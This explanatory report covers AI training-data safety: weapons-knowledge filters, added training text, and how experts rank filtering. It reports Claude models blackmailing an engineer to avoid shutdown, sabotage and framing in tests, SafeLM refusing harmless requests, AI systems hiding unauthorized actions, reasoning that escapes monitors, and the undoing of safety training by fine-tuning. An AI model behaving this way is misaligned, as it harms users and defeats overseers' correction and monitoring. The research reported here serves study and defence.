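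xAI sued California at the end of December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets without compensation, and that compelling it to publish the information violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details about datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that the law would make it reveal any.

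## What do developers and researchers now expect of work on training data?

Most developers and researchers now expect work on training data to be one useful safeguard among several. Experts consider filtering this data one of the best ways to make an open-weight model resist misuse, but mainly when the filter removes a broad field of knowledge. Some developers now add text instead to improve how a model behaves, such as stories about AI systems that act ethically. Few companies publish enough for outsiders to tell whether their filters work.

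### What developers say they filter

For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues took the most downloaded open-weight 2025 language model from each of ten organisations, as of October that year, and checked what its maker had written about safety. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety. IBM gave it a section in its report on Granite 3.3, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote about a paragraph, and Google (for Gemma 3) and Alibaba (for Qwen3) wrote one to three sentences. The four that didn't mention it included DeepSeek (for R1) and Z.ai (for GLM-4.5).

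These counts are only a rough guide to practice, because a company may filter its data without writing about it, and some of the six were describing later stages of training rather than pretraining. Casper and colleagues also found that developers often leave out how much data they removed and how much computing power they used to do it, which makes it hard to tell why one filter succeeds and another fails. Documentation for closed models is no clearer. Anthropic, for example, mentions "classification" of the data in its system cards without specifying what it looked for.

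Outsiders can't check such statements either. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it left certain data out of training, but the proof would take far too much computation for a training run with trillions of examples.

### OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss

OpenAI has disclosed more than most developers about a filter for dangerous knowledge. In August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. OpenAI was therefore already filtering out weapons knowledge when Anthropic and EleutherAI published their experiments.

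The card's account of pretraining doesn't give the amount of text removed or the filters' error rate. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This blunt measure presumably removed as much harmless biology as dangerous biology.

For the same paper, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b the way a malicious user might, but the model still didn't reach the company's threshold for high capability. That supports the decision to release it, but doesn't show that the filter worked, because a model that isn't capable enough would stay below the threshold even without a filter. Casper and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that this filter was ineffective, and they suspect that a filter's effectiveness depends heavily on the details of how a developer builds it. The cleanest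 test would compare gpt-oss with a copy trained on unfiltered data. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, so a copy made only for comparison would have been very expensive.

### A new model without a weapons filter

More recent models don't necessarily have stricter filters. In November 2026 Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual material and personal data from the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The section on filtering doesn't report how much text was removed or any tests of the filters, and it doesn't mention weapons knowledge. The company plans "tailored proactive detection for individual harms".

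Reflection describes its refusal training in much more detail, including the ratio of harmless to harmful requests (one to five). In Reflection's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. But people who download Beam can undo this training by fine-tuning, which would leave them with a model that knows a lot of virology. On 107 questions about practical laboratory virology, Beam scored 52 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts, and tied for third among 13 open models. These questions exclude explicitly hazardous material, so the score doesn't show that Beam could help someone build a weapon.

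Computing power is unlikely to be the reason for leaving out a weapons filter. By the usual estimate, pretraining Beam took

$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. EleutherAI spent $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations on filtering for a dataset of 550 billion tokens. At the same rate per token, filtering Beam's data would take about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$, or a third of one percent of the pretraining compute. The share is even smaller than EleutherAI's 0.83 percent because the work of filtering grows with the amount of text, while the work of training also grows with the size of the model.

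Reflection's way of assessing risk suggests a better explanation for why it didn't filter. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. By this standard, a filter would achieve little, because someone looking for virology knowledge could download GLM-5.2, which scored 56.4 percent on the same test. Reflection doesn't give this as its reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that when models are judged this way, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If every developer compares its model only with those already available, none has much reason to filter first.

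### From removing text to adding it

Filtering can also make a model's behaviour worse. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and fine-tuned each one on school mathematics problems. Harmless training like this often weakens a model's safety. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

The model trained on raw data behaved unsafely 38.8 percent of the time. Training only on text rated as safe raised the rate. When the researchers added unsafe text rewritten more responsibly, the rate fell to 33.6 percent. Rewriting didn't work for the most toxic material, so they used examples of refusals instead. Adding these examples and lessons in ethics made the model safer still.

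One possible explanation is that a model that has never read about a harmful subject has also never read anyone dealing with it responsibly. The result fits EleutherAI researchers' view that filtering is better at keeping scientific facts out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour.

Adding refusals to training data can make a model too cautious. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' model. SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling the style inappropriate, and it wouldn't help design an advertisement for nappies because they are children's products. These examples were chosen by researchers with a competing method and don't show how common the problem is. Their method trains a model to reflect regularly on safety during pretraining. On one jailbreak test, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 9.89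 to 2.92 percent before fine-tuning, and a variant reduced it to 1.01 percent.

#### Text about AI

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, some of it about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to behave that way. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of this text. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't eliminate them.

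O'Brien worked on both this study and EleutherAI's. Together, the two are a good indication of how expectations have become more specific. Developers and researchers now expect to remove training data to keep models from learning hazardous facts, and to add data to shape how models behave.

Anthropic now uses added training text in its products. When the company tested its Claude 4 models on fictional dilemmas in 2025, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened because safety training had not covered such cases. The training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the models acted on their own with tools. The researchers think the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters usually do in stories. In support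 of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

To change what the model expected of AI characters, researchers generated stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act). They trained a base model, which has only been through pretraining, on this material before its usual post-training. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

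Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on similar documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had discussed. The documents therefore change what a model learns from fine-tuning.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

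Kutasov and colleagues also compared different kinds of example conversations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average across three tests, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Added examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model does the right thing in dilemmas similar to the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
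| The same, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the test-like dilemmas and took about a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added examples.

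A low score on these tests is also better evidence of good behavior in general when the training was very different from the tests. Anthropic trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and Sonnet's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The model trained on advice, by contrast, also did best on a broader audit.

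*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

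The two accounts are partly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had shown that the most obvious kind of training carries over badly, and they warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. But Lindsey was writing about a company, Anthropic, that had already used the better methods in every model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement, not an experimental result. However, Lindsey investigates these failures, and the remark is a good reason to doubt that a few million well-chosen tokens can determine how a model behaves in every situation.

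### How experts rank filtering

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts helped to produce, recommends filtering training data, but with reservations. It calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities and promising for open-weight models, and adds that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The obstacles it lists include cost, errors, the many languages of the web, and text that is harmful in one context and harmless in another.

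For preventing misuse in general, the report is more positive about filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which it calls very effective though open to some attacks. It recommends combining safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Its example combines a safety-trained model, input filters, output filters and monitors, but doesn't include filtering the training data. This ranking assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the input and output filters, but that doesn't restore what was filtered out of the training data.

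*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ranks data curation higher for open-weight models, calling it "a state-of-the-art method for making models more benign under modifications". But it cautions that nobody understands which capabilities data curation works for or how to do it well at scale.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* provisionally answers the first of these questions. Filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out a simple tendency, such as toxicity, or a niche scientific topic does not. Hacking is an open question, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

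These assessments aren't independent. Casper co-led EleutherAI's filtering study, is an author of *Open Technical Problems* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and wrote work that the Singapore Consensus cites on this point. Much of the agreement therefore traces back to a few experiments on small models. But Casper openly discusses the limits in these papers. *Open Technical Problems* warns that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it's unclear whether any resistance to tampering can seriously hinder an attacker.

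Unlearning has fallen in these rankings. In 2024 the researchers behind WMDP preferred it to filtering. *Open Technical Problems*, which one of them, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote, reports that people outside the original research teams have consistently undone unlearning with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The paper still calls for more research on unlearning, and suggests applying it for longer or during pretraining.

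### Evidence, cost and new threats

The move away from unlearning followed evidence that researchers could recover the knowledge it was meant to remove. Anthropic also based its changes to safety training on evidence, first from a failure in testing and then from experiments on possible causes. A developer with different models could repeat those experiments and might reach a different conclusion.

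Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering against weapons mainly because Jerry Wei thought an effective filter would remove too much useful science. Its 2026 work on removable modules for dual-use knowledge is an attempt to reduce that loss. If the modules worked in a full-sized model, much of Wei's objection would disappear, although the company would still have to decide who gets the complete version.

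The threats have also changed. Search tools weaken the case for filtering, because a model can use them to look up what it never learned. But the case grows stronger as open-weight models become more capable, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

A third change could make filtering and monitoring work less well together. Rathi and Radford expected a filtered model to need long written reasoning for a dangerous task, which would give monitors more chances to notice it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If a filtered model could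 also reason without writing, it might work out some of the knowledge it lacks and leave nothing for a monitor to read.
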